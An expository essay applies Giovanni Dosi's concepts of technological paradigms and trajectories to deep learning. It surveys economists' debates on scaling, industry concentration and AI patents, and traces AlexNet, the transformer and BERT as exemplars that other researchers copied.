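# Technological Paradigms and Trajectories: What the Theory Says About Scaling Deep Learning

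## What are a technological paradigm and a technological trajectory?

A technological paradigm is the outlook that engineers in a field share: the problems they think worth solving, the kinds of solution they try, and the knowledge and materials they use. A technological trajectory is the direction in which a technology improves while that outlook holds. The economist Giovanni Dosi introduced both terms in *Technological paradigms and technological trajectories* (1982) to explain why technical progress continues steadily in one direction for long periods and then changes direction. Economists of innovation have since applied them to aircraft, tractors, semiconductors and telephone exchanges.

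Deep learning, which is machine learning with neural networks of many layers, is a recent candidate for a technological trajectory. For more than a decade, researchers have improved it largely by making the networks bigger and training them on more data with more computation. The results have risen steadily, but economists mean a good deal more by "trajectory" than a rising curve, so steady improvement isn't enough to show that the term applies.

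### Where the ideas came from

The word "paradigm" comes from Thomas Kuhn, a historian of science, who published *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* in 1962. Kuhn held that scientists in a mature field spend most of their careers on "normal science", in which they take the same basic assumptions for granted and work on the puzzles those assumptions leave open. They learn from exemplars, which are solved problems that students work through and later imitate when they face something new. García Farjat's *Sobre los paradigmas tecnológicos de G. Dosi* finds both ideas in Dosi's theory, where engineers also work from model examples and the technological trajectory is the counterpart of normal science. In engineering, the exemplar is usually a working machine or process that later designers copy and extend.

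Imre Lakatos, a philosopher of science who was partly answering Kuhn, supplied the idea of a heuristic with two halves. The positive heuristic is a set of hints about what to work on next. The negative heuristic is a rule against blaming the core assumptions when a result goes wrong. García Farjat describes the technological version as directions to follow and directions to avoid, which is looser than the original. Lakatos was describing how scientists shield a theory from refutation, whereas Dosi wanted to explain why engineers leave whole families of solutions untried. Dosi wrote of a strong exclusion effect, in which engineers and the organisations that employ them concentrate on a few directions and are "blind" to other possibilities. This is a stronger claim than saying that they reject those possibilities, because they would have to consider an option to reject it.

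The term "trajectory" also came from earlier work. In 1977 the American economists Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter used "natural trajectory" to mean the long drift of production towards mechanisation and automation. This drift appears across industries and countries, largely regardless of changes in relative prices, so prices alone cannot explain it. Nelson partly withdrew the word "natural" when he and Dosi remarked, in *Technical Change and Industrial Dynamics as Evolutionary Processes* (2009), that strictly speaking there is nothing natural about such a trajectory. Dosi added, roughly, the idea that each trajectory arises from a particular body of knowledge. If practitioners abandon that knowledge for another, the direction of progress should change.

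The parallel with science is loose. STEPS Centre's *Technological paradigms and technological trajectories*, a short summary of Dosi's 1982 article, notes his admission that the similarities may be tenuous. In Kuhn's account, anomalies accumulate until they cause a crisis, but García Farjat observes that anomalies and crises get little attention in the technological version. *From cientifics paradigms to technological paradigms* questions whether technological paradigms belong to communities as Kuhn's do, since engineers often work for rival firms and keep secrets from one another. These gaps are real, but the claims about technology depend on evidence from technology, not on whether Kuhn was right about physics.

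### Definitions

Martinelli, in *An emerging paradigm or just another trajectory?*, quotes the original definition of a paradigm as a "'model' and a 'pattern' of solution of selected technological problems", resting on selected principles from the natural sciences and selected material technologies. "Selected" is the key word, because people in any field could work on other problems, use other science and build with other materials, but they have settled on a few of each.

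A trajectory is a path through what Dosi and Nelson call the space of techno-economic characteristics. An aircraft, for example, is a point in that space whose coordinates are its takeoff weight, horsepower, cruise speed, wing load and range, and each new model adds another point. The points form a trajectory when many designers, often working separately, change their designs in much the same direction for a long time. Aircraft have had two trajectories, one civil and one military, and both are roughly straight lines on logarithmic scales.

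Products on the same trajectory still vary widely, since producers try different compromises between, say, speed and range. A trajectory also supports only a limited kind of forecast. Practitioners can extend it forward to learn a good deal about what is likely to come next, but Dosi and Nelson warn that this falls far short of an unbiased estimate of how long the next advance will take or what it will cost, let alone which firm will succeed.

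### The parts of a paradigm

Dosi and Nelson start with three constituents and then add two more. The first is a body of practice, which consists of the procedures people use to achieve some end and the equipment those procedures need. Much of the knowledge involved is tacit, meaning that the people who have it cannot fully explain it. For example, a cake recipe omits what an experienced cook does without thinking, and according to them, no good product comes from written recipes alone.

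Many fields also have a model artifact, a shared idea of what the finished product should look like. Large passenger aircraft from different makers resemble each other because their designers share general design concepts. When one arrangement of components becomes standard, economists call it a dominant design. Dosi and Nelson discuss pharmaceuticals as an exception. Two drugs for the same disease may have molecular structures with less in common than a 1937 Volkswagen Beetle and a 2000 Ferrari. Drug researchers still share a characteristic knowledge base and characteristic ways of searching, so the field counts as a paradigm even though it has no standard product.

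Practitioners also share a body of understanding that comes partly from science and partly from operating experience, though some of it is private to firms. It includes an idea of why the prevailing practice works, which Dosi and Nelson describe as generally imperfect. Engineers can therefore work within a paradigm without a good theory of why their methods succeed.

Search heuristics are the rules of thumb that practitioners use to decide where to look for improvements and where not to. In organic chemicals, researchers use basic science to develop molecules with the properties they need. Drug researchers must also match the molecule to a receptor and a disease. In microelectronics, researchers look for ways to make circuits smaller, equipment that can write chips at that scale, and better programming logic. Martinelli borrows the engineer and historian Walter Vincenti's image of a blind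 person going down an unfamiliar passage with a cane and a wall to touch. The person does not know what lies ahead, but their steps are far from random.

A heuristic is easy to confuse with the curve that results from it. Martinelli treats Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, as the heuristic of making things smaller. Dosi and Nelson use the same law to illustrate a trajectory. Both readings are reasonable, since engineers who follow the heuristic produce the curve. But one can continue without the other, because engineers may keep following the heuristic after it stops producing gains, or may keep the curve rising by some new means.

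The last part is a set of criteria for progress, which practitioners use to judge whether one version is better than another. These criteria vary between technologies. The economist Carlota Perez (2009), in *Technological revolutions and techno-economic paradigms*, points out that people expect microprocessors to become faster, smaller, cheaper and more versatile. In the 1950s and 1960s, people expected cars and aeroplanes to become faster and bigger, and versatility was not a goal.

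### Normal progress, radical innovation and the valve

Dosi and Nelson call progress along an existing trajectory "normal", however large or fast it is, and reserve "radical innovation" for innovations that accompany a change of paradigm. A hundredfold improvement, which most people would call radical, may therefore be normal in their sense. A radical innovation may also be unimpressive at first. Perez notes that such innovations usually enter the market in a relatively primitive version.

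Their example is the electronic valve. A thermionic valve, or vacuum tube, controls an electric current with a heated electrode in an evacuated glass bulb. Engineers tried to improve the valve's heat loss and vacuum, and to make it smaller and longer-lasting. Solid-state components such as the transistor came next, and these control the current inside a piece of semiconducting material. Heat loss became relatively less important, and miniaturisation became far more important.

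Valve engineers already valued miniaturisation, but its importance changed with the transistor. According to Dosi and Nelson, a new paradigm usually has similar effects in other fields: some characteristics become easier to achieve, new ones become desirable, and others lose importance. A valve engineer and a transistor engineer could have agreed on what their components were for and still disagreed about which prototype was most promising.

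Dosi and Nelson also reproduce long-run series on computing that look like a single trajectory over the whole period, even though they span successive families of devices. Anyone who plotted only the broadest measure could miss the change from one device to the next, which shows up in more specific characteristics such as heat loss.

### Four signs of a paradigm change

When a paradigm changes, Dosi and Nelson write, the knowledge base and the prototype artifacts differ from the old ones, the dimensions of performance shift, and engineers change their vision of what can come next. Elsewhere in the same chapter they tie each paradigm to its own search heuristics. From these remarks one can assemble four signs, shown here with the valve as the test case:

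1. The knowledge base changes. Valve makers needed to know about vacuums and heated electrodes, transistor makers about the physics of semiconducting solids.
2. The model artifact changes, in this case from the glass tube to the transistor and later the integrated circuit.
3. The search heuristics change. Shrinking the circuit and improving the equipment that writes it become the main places to look for progress.
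4. The dimensions of performance change, as heat loss gives way to miniaturisation.

The list is this report's own compilation. Dosi and Nelson do not number the signs or give a rule for how many a real change requires. The valve is an easy case because all four signs point the same way. When only one or two appear, it may be unclear whether a real change has occurred, since engineers often swap a component or adopt a new measure without changing much else. The list does not include speed of progress, market size or public excitement.

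### Perez's wider paradigm

Economists also use "paradigm" for something much larger. Perez's "techno-economic paradigm" is the common sense of a whole economy in a given period about which inputs are cheap, where the profitable opportunities lie, and how a well-run firm organises itself. She counts five technological revolutions since the 1770s, each with its own paradigm, and dates the latest from Intel's announcement of its microprocessor in 1971. Mass production brought standard products and tall hierarchies, and information technology brought networks and niche markets. She chose the term to connect her work with Dosi's, which is understandable but makes her concept easy to confuse with his. In the opening pages of the same paper, she also writes of "a trajectory or paradigm" as if trajectories and paradigms were the same thing.

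Dosi and Nelson's paradigms are small, such as the semiconductor or the internal combustion engine, and they describe one of Carlota Perez's paradigms as a constellation of many of these. The distinction matters because a change at one scale need not be a change at the other. A technology could reorganise much of the economy while its engineers went on improving it as they always had. Engineers could also replace the whole basis of a component that few people outside the industry ever notice. Claims about how researchers improve neural networks concern the smaller kind of paradigm.

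### Is any orderly series a trajectory?

A sceptic will object that nothing could count against the theory, because one can take any technology that has improved, pick a measure on which the improvement looks smooth, and call the line a trajectory. Martinelli, writing from inside the field, lends this some support by calling the empirical use of these concepts "still rather subjective". Dosi and Nelson say that analysts have generally found trajectory-like patterns whenever they "bothered to plot" the main features of a product or process over time. They offer this as evidence that trajectories are common, but a lax standard for what counts as a trajectory would produce the same result.

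They reply by asking what the record would look like without paradigms. If engineers could freely add, divide, recombine and substitute the elements of a technique, producers would spread out over the workable combinations of characteristics, because users want different things and prices differ between countries. The spread would widen with time. Observers instead find that designs cluster in a small part of the space of possible combinations and move through it along narrow paths. In the cooking analogy, a mixture of 90% eggs and 10% flour makes at most an omelette, whatever the price of eggs.

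Cimoli and Dosi (1995), in *Technological paradigms, patterns of learning and development*, turn the reply into something closer to a test. Let a product need two inputs, in quantities $x_1$ and $x_2$ per unit of output, at prices $p_1$ and $p_2$. One unit then costs

$$p_1 x_1 + p_2 x_2.$$

In the textbook model, firms choose among many known techniques, and a technique that uses less of one input uses more of the other. The cheapest technique depends on the inputs' relative prices, so firms that face different prices should make different choices. Cimoli and Dosi instead expect that at any moment one technique, or very few, will use less of both inputs than the rest. Such a technique costs less at any positive prices, so price differences cannot explain why other firms stay with worse ones. Cimoli and Dosi argue that those firms do not know how to do better.

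That claim is about a single moment, but Cimoli and Dosi also expect the best technique to move over time along a regular path, one that holds up under different relative prices and breaks when the underlying knowledge changes. A supposed trajectory that changed direction whenever energy became more expensive relative to labour would be evidence against this. They accept that a lasting price shock can tip the choice between rival paradigms, where rivals exist, and can focus the search for new ones. They call the evidence "admittedly scattered".

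The reply rules out perfect malleability, which few engineers ever believed in. It is weaker as evidence that a shared outlook causes designs to cluster, because physical limits, or customers who all wanted the same thing, would produce clustering even among engineers who had never met. Separating the outlook from these other causes requires evidence about the outlook that does not come from the curve.

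Martinelli provides an example of such evidence in her study of the telephone switch, the equipment that connects calls, which went through seven generations. She used citations among 6,214 patents from 1924 to 2003 to identify the most important ones, read what problems their inventors described and how they tried to solve them, and checked her reading in interviews with engineers of the time. She found that the same heuristics could persist through several generations of hardware, and she dates the emergence of a new paradigm to the mid-1990s because the heuristics changed sharply then. Someone who looked only at the machines might have counted every generation as a revolution. Her method still requires someone to judge when two patents express the same heuristic, but that judgement doesn't depend on how smooth a trend line looks.

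Dosi, Orsenigo and Sylos Labini (2002), in *Technology and the Economy*, call the robustness of the trajectory concept a "primarily empirical question". This seems right, and the question has to be settled separately for each technology. For deep learning, a smooth curve of falling error is compatible with the theory but is weak evidence for it. Stronger evidence would show which systems researchers copy, where they look first for improvements, and what they leave alone.

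### The vocabulary of deep learning

A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic. In a basic layer, each unit multiplies the numbers coming in by a set of weights, adds up the products, puts the sum through a fixed non-linear function and passes the result to the next layer. In symbols, the layer turns a list of numbers $x$ into $f(Wx+b)$, where $W$ and $b$ contain the adjustable numbers, or parameters. Large networks have billions of parameters, which a program sets during training. The program runs examples through the network, measures the error in the output, and shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error. It repeats this a very large number of times.

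A language model is a neural network that predicts text. Software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each position the model gives a probability to every token that might come next. In pretraining, the first and most general stage of training, the model learns to make these predictions on a very large collection of text. Developers then usually train the model further, for instance to follow instructions or solve problems with checkable answers.

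Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). For a network of a given design, it grows roughly with the number of parameters multiplied by the number of training tokens, so doubling both requires about four times the compute. Inference is the use of the trained model to produce answers, normally with its parameters fixed. Developers can also use more compute at this stage, which researchers call inference-time scaling, for example by having the model generate a long chain of reasoning before it answers.

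## Who has called deep learning a technological paradigm, and what do they mean?

Several writers have applied Dosi's terms to artificial intelligence, but few apply them to deep learning itself. Some mean AI as a whole, others mean the building of ever larger models, and a single work can shift between meanings. *Deep Learning in Science* (2020), for example, studies one technique but places AI "at the heart of the current technological paradigm" and compares it with past technological revolutions. *A narrowing of AI research?* (2020) cites Dosi on how the design of AI systems shapes AI's trajectory. The same evidence can point to a new paradigm under one definition and to normal progress under another.

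### From scaling to concentration

The most direct application comes from Moggi (2026), in *The AI Regime*, a working paper from the Scuola Superiore Sant'Anna in Pisa that thanks Dosi for reviewing it. Moggi treats AI as a trajectory of large-scale statistical learning whose dominant search heuristic is scaling. Developers who want a better model look first to more parameters, more data and more computation. He argues that this heuristic leads to an industry with few dominant firms, in four steps:

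1. The heuristic favours scale. Performance improves most when computation, data and model design grow together, so many small projects achieve less than one large one.
2. Scale favours firms with computing power and capital. Training a leading model has a very high fixed cost, while serving one more user costs little.
3. Capital lets those firms integrate, which means controlling several layers of the business at once, from chips and data centres to models and applications.
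4. Integration protects their position and their rents, which are profits above what competition would allow.

Better models also attract more users, whose data help improve the next model. Moggi expects the resulting concentration to last unless scaling becomes less effective or governments change who has access to computing power and data. He limits the claim to infrastructure and leading models, since many smaller firms still compete to build applications on top of them.

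Only part of the first step has good support. Scaling laws, the fitted formulas that relate a model's error to its size, data and compute, show that larger models do better. But a search heuristic concerns where researchers look first, and Moggi offers little direct evidence of that.

The second step holds for anyone who wants to train the world's best model, but the third is weaker. Moggi's main examples of integration are Google, which designs chips and trains models itself, and Microsoft, which works partly through partnerships with model developers. Companies can evidently use their capital to form a partnership instead of an integrated firm, and partners can later separate.

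For the fourth step, Moggi compares the world's most valuable companies in 2005, 2015 and 2025. Four of the five he lists for 2015 remain on the 2025 list, with Nvidia in place of Meta. This suggests that large technology firms keep their positions. But their market value also reflects telephones, advertising and online shopping, so it is a poor measure of rents from AI models. Concentration also would not confirm that scaling is the heuristic, because any technology with high fixed costs tends to have few producers.

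Moggi also describes AI in two ways. In one place he calls it a trajectory, and elsewhere a "regime" within the semiconductor paradigm, meaning the pattern of competition and learning in an industry. He adopts the second description partly to avoid overstating how new AI is. His most useful remark about deep learning is that large language models extend its trajectory without bringing a fundamentally new way of learning.

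### Could small models undo the paradigm?

*Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation*, Kembery's 2024 Cambridge master's dissertation, defines the paradigm differently, as "Big Compute". This is the assumption that capability depends on computing power, together with the industry and regulations that have grown up around it. Including the industry has some basis in Dosi's 1982 article, which also discusses the industrial structures associated with a paradigm. If capable models need huge data centres, few firms can build such models, and regulators can find those firms. Regulators can also use training compute as a rough indicator of what a model will be able to do.

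Kembery argues that a rival "Proliferation" paradigm may undermine all this, as people get strong capabilities from models that are small, spread across many machines or free to download. His best evidence is that matching a given level of performance takes less compute over time. He cites one estimate that the compute needed to match a leading 2012 image classifier fell 44-fold by 2019, and another that the efficiency of language models doubles every 8.4 months (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 13 months). If efficiency doubles every 8.4 months, a developer could reach the same performance with about a twentieth of the compute after three years.

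This is a problem for Moggi's second step when it comes to matching last year's models, but much less so at the frontier, because a firm with a large cluster can use the more efficient method too and train a better model. Small models may also depend on large ones. Microsoft's Phi models, one of Kembery's examples, were trained partly on textbook-style material that OpenAI's larger GPT-3.5 had generated. Kembery suggests that progress at the frontier may pull smaller models along in a "slipstream", though he is unsure whether this will make building them more or less attractive.

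There was little evidence for decentralised training when Kembery wrote. Akash, a marketplace for spare computing power, offered 85 of Nvidia's A100 chips, while he estimated that a mid-sized AI company might own 5,400. He acknowledges this, and adds that small models may run into unknown limits.

Even if Proliferation arrived, a small model with downloadable parameters would still be a neural network, and its developers would rely on much the same knowledge. Efficiency would become a more important dimension of performance, and the search heuristics would change if developers stopped looking first to size for improvements. Those are perhaps two of the four signs of a paradigm change. Much of what Kembery describes, such as developers publishing their models or hiding them from regulators, concerns who has a model rather than how engineers improve it. The shift could therefore transform regulation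 without changing the engineering paradigm much.

### A new paradigm or part of computing?

Moggi expects concentration because AI follows a particular trajectory. In *Is Artificial Intelligence Generating a New Paradigm?*, Damioli, Van Roy and colleagues (2024) ask whether AI is departing from the paradigm of information and communication technology (ICT), which includes computers, software and the internet. They look for the opposite of concentration, because they expect a new paradigm to bring young firms into a field, change which firms lead it and spread invention beyond the old industry. They expect large incumbents to take over later, once the trajectory has settled.

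They searched patent titles and abstracts worldwide for AI keywords and linked the results to company records. This gave them 23,915 applicants and about 101,600 patent families from 2000 to 2016. A patent family groups the filings that cover the same invention, so an invention that someone patents in five countries counts once. They found changes on several indicators:

- Core ICT industries accounted for about 50% of AI patents in the early 2000s and about 35% by the mid-2010s. Service industries outside that core went from about 12% to 36%.
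- The 50 most active applicants held about half of each year's AI patents at the start and less than 30% at the end.
- First-time AI patenters rose from just above 55% of each year's AI applicants in the mid-2000s to almost 70% a decade later. Their average age fell from 19 years to 12.
- Applicants filed an average of 24.4 non-AI patent families in the three years before their first AI patent and 43.6 in the three years after, a rise of 78.7%. Over comparable periods, non-AI patenting in the whole sample grew by 5.9%.

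To measure the reshuffling, Damioli and colleagues ranked applicants by their patents and compared each year's ranking with the previous one, using Spearman's rank correlation:

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

$n$ is the number of applicants and $d_i$ is the change in applicant $i$'s rank. A value of 1 means the order stayed the same, and a value near 0 means last year's order is almost unrelated to this year's. For AI patents the figure fell from about 0.3 to less than 0.1, while for the same applicants' other patents it stayed around 0.85.

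Some of these results are weaker than they look. The typical applicant in a given year filed only about three AI patent families, so one extra patent could move it far up the ranking. But the correlation also fell among the top 50 applicants, so small numbers probably don't fully explain the decline. Concentration fell partly because there were more applicants, with 50 applicants making up 6% of all applicants in 2000 but less than 1% in 2016.

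The study acknowledges that it has no proper comparison group for the surge in other patents. Firms may start patenting in AI because they are already expanding their research. About 80% of the extra patents came from the tenth of applicants that had previously filed the most non-AI patents.

The two accounts of concentration could both be true. The field may have been open in its early years and become concentrated later, and patent counts don't measure control over leading models. But if concentration can fall early in a paradigm and rise later, then concentration alone can't show that a paradigm exists.

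A bigger limitation is that the data end in 2016, before large language models and one year before the transformer, the network design those models use. The sample also underrepresents American applicants, and the keywords cover AI of every kind, so the results don't separate deep learning from the rest of AI. *The direction of technical change in AI and the trajectory effects* (Iori, Martinelli and Mina, 2021) also studies AI patents as a whole, to trace the influence of government funding.

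Damioli and colleagues also quote Dosi's definition of a paradigm but apply it to the larger kind that Carlota Perez describes. Their examples are steam-powered manufacturing, mass production and the digital revolution, and they expect a new paradigm every 50 or 60 years. In the abstract of the published version, *Is artificial intelligence leading to a new technological paradigm?* (Damioli, Van Roy and colleagues, 2025), they add that AI may instead be "a major radical transformation within the ICT paradigm". This hedge is sensible and brings them closer to Perez (2024), who regards AI as a key development within the ICT revolution in *What Is AI's Place in History?* Even if she is right, deep learning could still be a paradigm of Dosi's smaller kind.

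### One technology or a system?

A different objection is that AI isn't a single technology. In *Artificial Intelligence's New Clothes?*, Vannuccini and Prytkova (2021) responded to economists who called AI a general-purpose technology. Such a technology, electricity being a standard example, is used in many industries, keeps improving, and prompts further innovation wherever firms adopt it. Vannuccini and Prytkova argued that AI had many uses but that few firms relied on it heavily. In a US Census Bureau survey covering 2017, fewer than 3% of firms reported testing or using machine learning. That figure is far too old to show how widely firms use AI now, so this part of their case needs newer evidence.

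Vannuccini and Prytkova's other argument has held up better. They argue that AI improves through joint advances in algorithms, computing hardware and data, which come from different producers and advance at different rates, so it is hard to say which of them caused a given improvement. They prefer to call AI a large technical system, a term historians of technology use for railways and electricity grids. Such a system has "reverse salients", components that fall behind and hold back the rest, and it gains momentum as it grows, which makes it harder to redirect.

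Different users also pull the system in different directions. Makers of self-driving cars want accurate algorithms and energy-efficient chips, while drug companies want algorithms they can explain and medical data they can lawfully use. In 2021, Vannuccini and Prytkova thought several trajectories were still possible, including centralised and distributed versions of AI. But the published version of their paper, *Artificial Intelligence's new clothes?* (2024), described the industry as "rapidly ossifying".

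This is a useful warning against crediting deep learning with everything that makes AI better. If chipmakers double the computation that a dollar buys, researchers may build larger networks without any new idea about networks. But deep learning could still be a paradigm. Dosi's definition includes "selected material technologies", and designers of jet aircraft share an outlook even though they buy engines from someone else. One can study how researchers improve neural networks and treat chips as a related technology with its own trajectory.

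### Choosing the unit

The same difficulty arises with older technologies. *Scaling Trajectories in Civil Aircraft (1913-1997)* (2010) treats vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits as successive paradigms, but the long-run computing data that Dosi and Nelson reproduce look like a single trajectory.

Counts of the paradigms within AI vary in the same way. *The Paradigm Shifts in Artificial Intelligence*, an essay that uses Kuhn's concept of a paradigm rather than Dosi's, finds four: expert systems, machine learning, deep learning and "general intelligence" (pretrained models that can do many tasks). Each has an exemplar, but the last two share the same one, the deep neural network, so they would count as one paradigm if exemplars defined paradigms. The essay separates them because a pretrained model can handle tasks it wasn't specifically trained for, whereas Moggi sees no new way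 of learning in such models.

The table applies the four signs of a paradigm change to the main candidates.

| Unit | What changed | Verdict in Dosi's sense | Closest view |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI as a whole | Researchers moved from hand-written rules to learning from data, so the knowledge base and heuristics changed within the unit | Too broad: it contains more than one paradigm | Perez places AI within the ICT revolution; Damioli and colleagues leave the question open |
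| Neural networks of many layers | Networks learn features that people used to design by hand; the model artifact and the places to look for improvement changed | The best candidate for a paradigm | *The Paradigm Shifts in Artificial Intelligence* makes deep learning a paradigm |
| The transformer | The arrangement of the network changed, but it still learns by adjusting parameters to reduce error | A design within deep learning | Moggi treats it as part of the deep learning trajectory |
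| The scaling of language models | Models, datasets and training compute grew | A candidate trajectory | Moggi calls scaling the dominant heuristic; Kembery builds a paradigm around it |

The second row is debatable, because one could draw the boundary around machine learning as a whole. Earlier machine learning also fitted models to data by reducing a measure of error, and researchers were already using neural networks in the 1980s. The argument for the narrower boundary is that practitioners' daily work changed. They used to spend much of their effort deciding how to represent an image or a medical record for the model. A deep network works from the raw data, so they now put that effort into the network and its training.

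Choosing deep learning as the paradigm, which is narrower than AI and broader than scaling, also keeps the theory testable. Almost any change in method would count as normal progress if the paradigm were AI, while an end to scaling would be a paradigm change by definition if the paradigm were scaling, even if researchers kept training the same networks in the same way. From here on, deep learning is the paradigm, and scaling, the growth of models together with their training data and training compute, is its candidate trajectory.

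## Which systems became the models that others copied?

If deep learning is a paradigm, researchers should have learned it partly by copying and extending exemplars. The usual candidates between 2012 and 2020 are AlexNet, the transformer, BERT, GPT-2 and GPT-3. All of them did well on some test, but a system that wins a contest is an exemplar only if it changes what other people build.

### AlexNet and the ImageNet contest

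ImageNet is a collection of about 15 million hand-labelled photographs. From 2010 its organisers ran a yearly contest on part of it. Entrants trained their programs on about 1.2 million images in 1,000 categories, then used them to label 150,000 new ones. A program could offer five labels for each image, and its top-5 error was the share of images for which all five were wrong.

The winners in 2010 and 2011 used features that researchers had designed by hand, such as numerical summaries of the edges around a point in the image. A fairly simple classifier then learned which combinations of features went with which label. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2012), in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, replaced the hand-designed features with a network that learned features from the pixels. Their network, which others named AlexNet, had eight layers and about 60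 million parameters. The first five layers slid small grids of weights across the image, so a grid that learned to detect an edge in one corner could detect it anywhere.

Training took five or six days on two graphics processors, chips that perform many simple operations at once. The units used the function $\max(0,x)$, which made training several times faster than it was with the smoother functions then in common use. The program cropped and mirrored the training images to make more of them. It also switched off a random half of the units in two layers at each step ("dropout") so that no unit could depend too heavily on particular others.

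Several of these parts were older. Many researchers studied multilayer networks in the 1980s but found those with many layers very difficult to train. The 2017 reprint of *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* attributes this difficulty to a shortage of labelled data and computation, and compares AlexNet's two-processor design to an earlier network by Dan Cireşan and colleagues. AlexNet combined these parts at a size few had tried, on a problem other researchers cared about.

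AlexNet's top-5 error in the 2012 ImageNet contest was 15.3%, against 26.2% for the runner-up. This comparison slightly overstates AlexNet's lead, because the 15.3% entry had trained on extra images. With only the contest's own data, AlexNet scored 16.4%, according to the organisers' history of the contest, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014). The research group AI Impacts, in *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition*, put the jump at three to six years of progress at the earlier rate, depending on how one transforms the error. This estimate is rough because the earlier rate comes from only two years of contests.

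The table shows the winning errors. The figures up to 2014 come from the organisers' history, and the later ones come from the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026). The last column is calculated from these figures.

| Year | Winner | Top-5 error | Reduction from the previous winner listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | NEC (hand-designed features) | 28.2% | – |
| 2011 | XRCE (hand-designed features) | 25.8% | 9% |
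| 2012 | AlexNet | 16.4% | 36% |
| 2013 | Clarifai | 11.7% | 29% |
| 2014 | GoogLeNet | 6.7% | 43% |
| 2015 | ResNet | 3.57% | 47% |
| 2017 | SENet | 2.25% | 37% (two years) |

The size of AlexNet's win doesn't set it apart. The winners of 2014 and 2015 improved on their predecessors by a larger proportion, yet their gains were normal progress in Dosi and Nelson's terms, because they were also deep convolutional networks.

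### What the other contestants did next

The contest drew 24 teams in 2013, more than in the previous three years combined. The organisers write that the "vast majority" of entries that year used deep convolutional networks, and that almost all of the 36 teams did in 2014. They don't give exact percentages, but the change was clearly fast, since AlexNet had been the only large deep network among the six teams in the 2012 classification task.

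At least some groups changed their methods after AlexNet. Oxford's Visual Geometry Group entered in 2012 with hand-designed features and had an error rate of 27.0%, then returned in 2014 with a deep network and had an error rate of 7.3%, just behind the winner. If the field had changed only because new people replaced those who left, that wouldn't show that anyone had learned from AlexNet.

It's harder to tell how much of this came from copying AlexNet in particular. The 2013 winner averaged several large convolutional networks, trained them on graphics processors and used dropout, a method close to AlexNet's. But only 4 of the 24 teams the organisers list for 2013, and 7 of the 32 for 2014, have the AlexNet paper among their key references. The lists are incomplete, and some teams have no references at all. Eight of the 2014 teams instead have R-CNN, which adapted AlexNet's design to find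 objects within a picture. Much of AlexNet's influence probably came indirectly, through later systems based on it.

Older methods stayed in use for a while. The 2013 winner in object detection still found objects with hand-designed colour features and used a convolutional network only to rescore the results.

In a prologue to the 2017 reprint of their paper, the AlexNet researchers recall that a leading vision conference rejected a neural-network paper by Yann LeCun and his collaborators because such a network gave no insight into how to design a vision system. This looks like Dosi's exclusion effect, though the account comes from the side that won. In the original paper, the researchers also gave anyone copying AlexNet a way to improve on it, writing that results could get better "simply by waiting for faster GPUs [graphics processors] and bigger datasets to become available."

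### The transformer

AlexNet was less help with language, where a program has to keep track of the order of words and of connections between distant ones. The standard tool was the recurrent network, which reads a sentence one token at a time and keeps a running summary, or hidden state. In symbols,

$$h_t = f(h_{t-1}, x_t),$$

where $x_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $h_t$ is the summary after reading it. A program can't compute the hundredth state until it has computed the ninety-ninth. Graphics processors are fast because they do many things at once, so this is a poor way to use them.

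At Google, Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, removed the recurrence. Their design, the transformer, connects positions through attention. From each token the network computes three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. It compares each token's query with every token's key, turns the resulting scores into weights that add up to 1, and uses the weights to take an average of the values. For all positions together, the calculation is

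$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V.$$

The rows of $Q$, $K$ and $V$ hold the queries, keys and values, and $d_k$ is the length of a key. Softmax turns scores into weights. Dividing by $\sqrt{d_k}$ stops the scores from growing so large that training stalls.

This formula can be computed for all tokens at once, and it consists mostly of matrix multiplications, which graphics processors do well. The number of successive steps in a recurrent layer grows with the length of the sentence, while an attention layer needs a fixed number. Attention also connects any two words directly, however far apart they are.

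One drawback of attention is that the computation in each layer grows with the square of the sequence length, so it needs less computation than recurrence only for fairly short sequences. Attention also ignores word order, so Vaswani and colleagues had to add a signal for each token's position. Only training becomes fully parallel, because the correct translation is already available then. The network can practise predicting all of its words at once, with a mask that hides the later words from each prediction. When it translates a new sentence, it still has to produce one token at a time.

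On a standard English-to-German test, the larger transformer scored 28.4 BLEU, a measure of how closely a translation matches human ones. The best earlier result was 26.36, from a combination of several models trained with more than three times as much compute. The smaller transformer, which trained for 12 hours on eight graphics processors, also beat the earlier German results, but several older systems outscored it in French.

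Like AlexNet, the Transformer was built around an existing technique, in this case attention. *Effective Approaches to Attention-based Neural Machine Translation* (2015) reports a gain of 2.8 BLEU from adding attention to a recurrent translator. Vaswani and colleagues showed that a translator could keep attention and do without the recurrence.

Other researchers quickly adopted the transformer. By late 2018, another Google team left a full description of it out of their paper because transformers had "become common". Recurrent networks remained in use for a while. *MLPerf Training Benchmark* (2019) describes a set of standard tasks for comparing the speed of training hardware. One translation task uses a transformer, and another uses the only recurrent network in the set. That network was less accurate, but recurrent networks still had many applications.

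### One model for many tasks

The first transformers learned from English sentences paired with their correct translations, about 4.5 million pairs for German, much as AlexNet learned from ImageNet photographs paired with their correct labels. The transformer's design was new, but it followed AlexNet's approach of training a deep network on a large set of examples with known answers.

*BERT*, by Devlin, Chang and colleagues at Google (2018), instead trained a network on ordinary text, 800 million words of books and 2.5 billion words of Wikipedia. The program picked 15% of the tokens at random, replaced most of them with a blank, and had the network predict the originals from the words on both sides. Nobody had to write the answers, because the text already contained them. The network also learned to judge whether one sentence had followed another in the source.

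After this first stage, called pretraining, researchers adapted the model to a particular task, such as deciding whether one sentence follows logically from another. They added a small output layer and continued training on labelled examples of the task. This second stage, called fine-tuning, took at most an hour on one of Google's specialised chips.

BERT set new records on eleven language tasks. On GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests, it scored 80.5, against 72.8 for an earlier pretrained transformer from OpenAI. The larger BERT had 340 million parameters, but size explains only part of the lead. Devlin and colleagues also trained a version the same size as OpenAI's model and nearly identical in design, except that it used the words on both sides of each position. This version averaged 79.6 over the GLUE tasks, against 75.1 for OpenAI's model.

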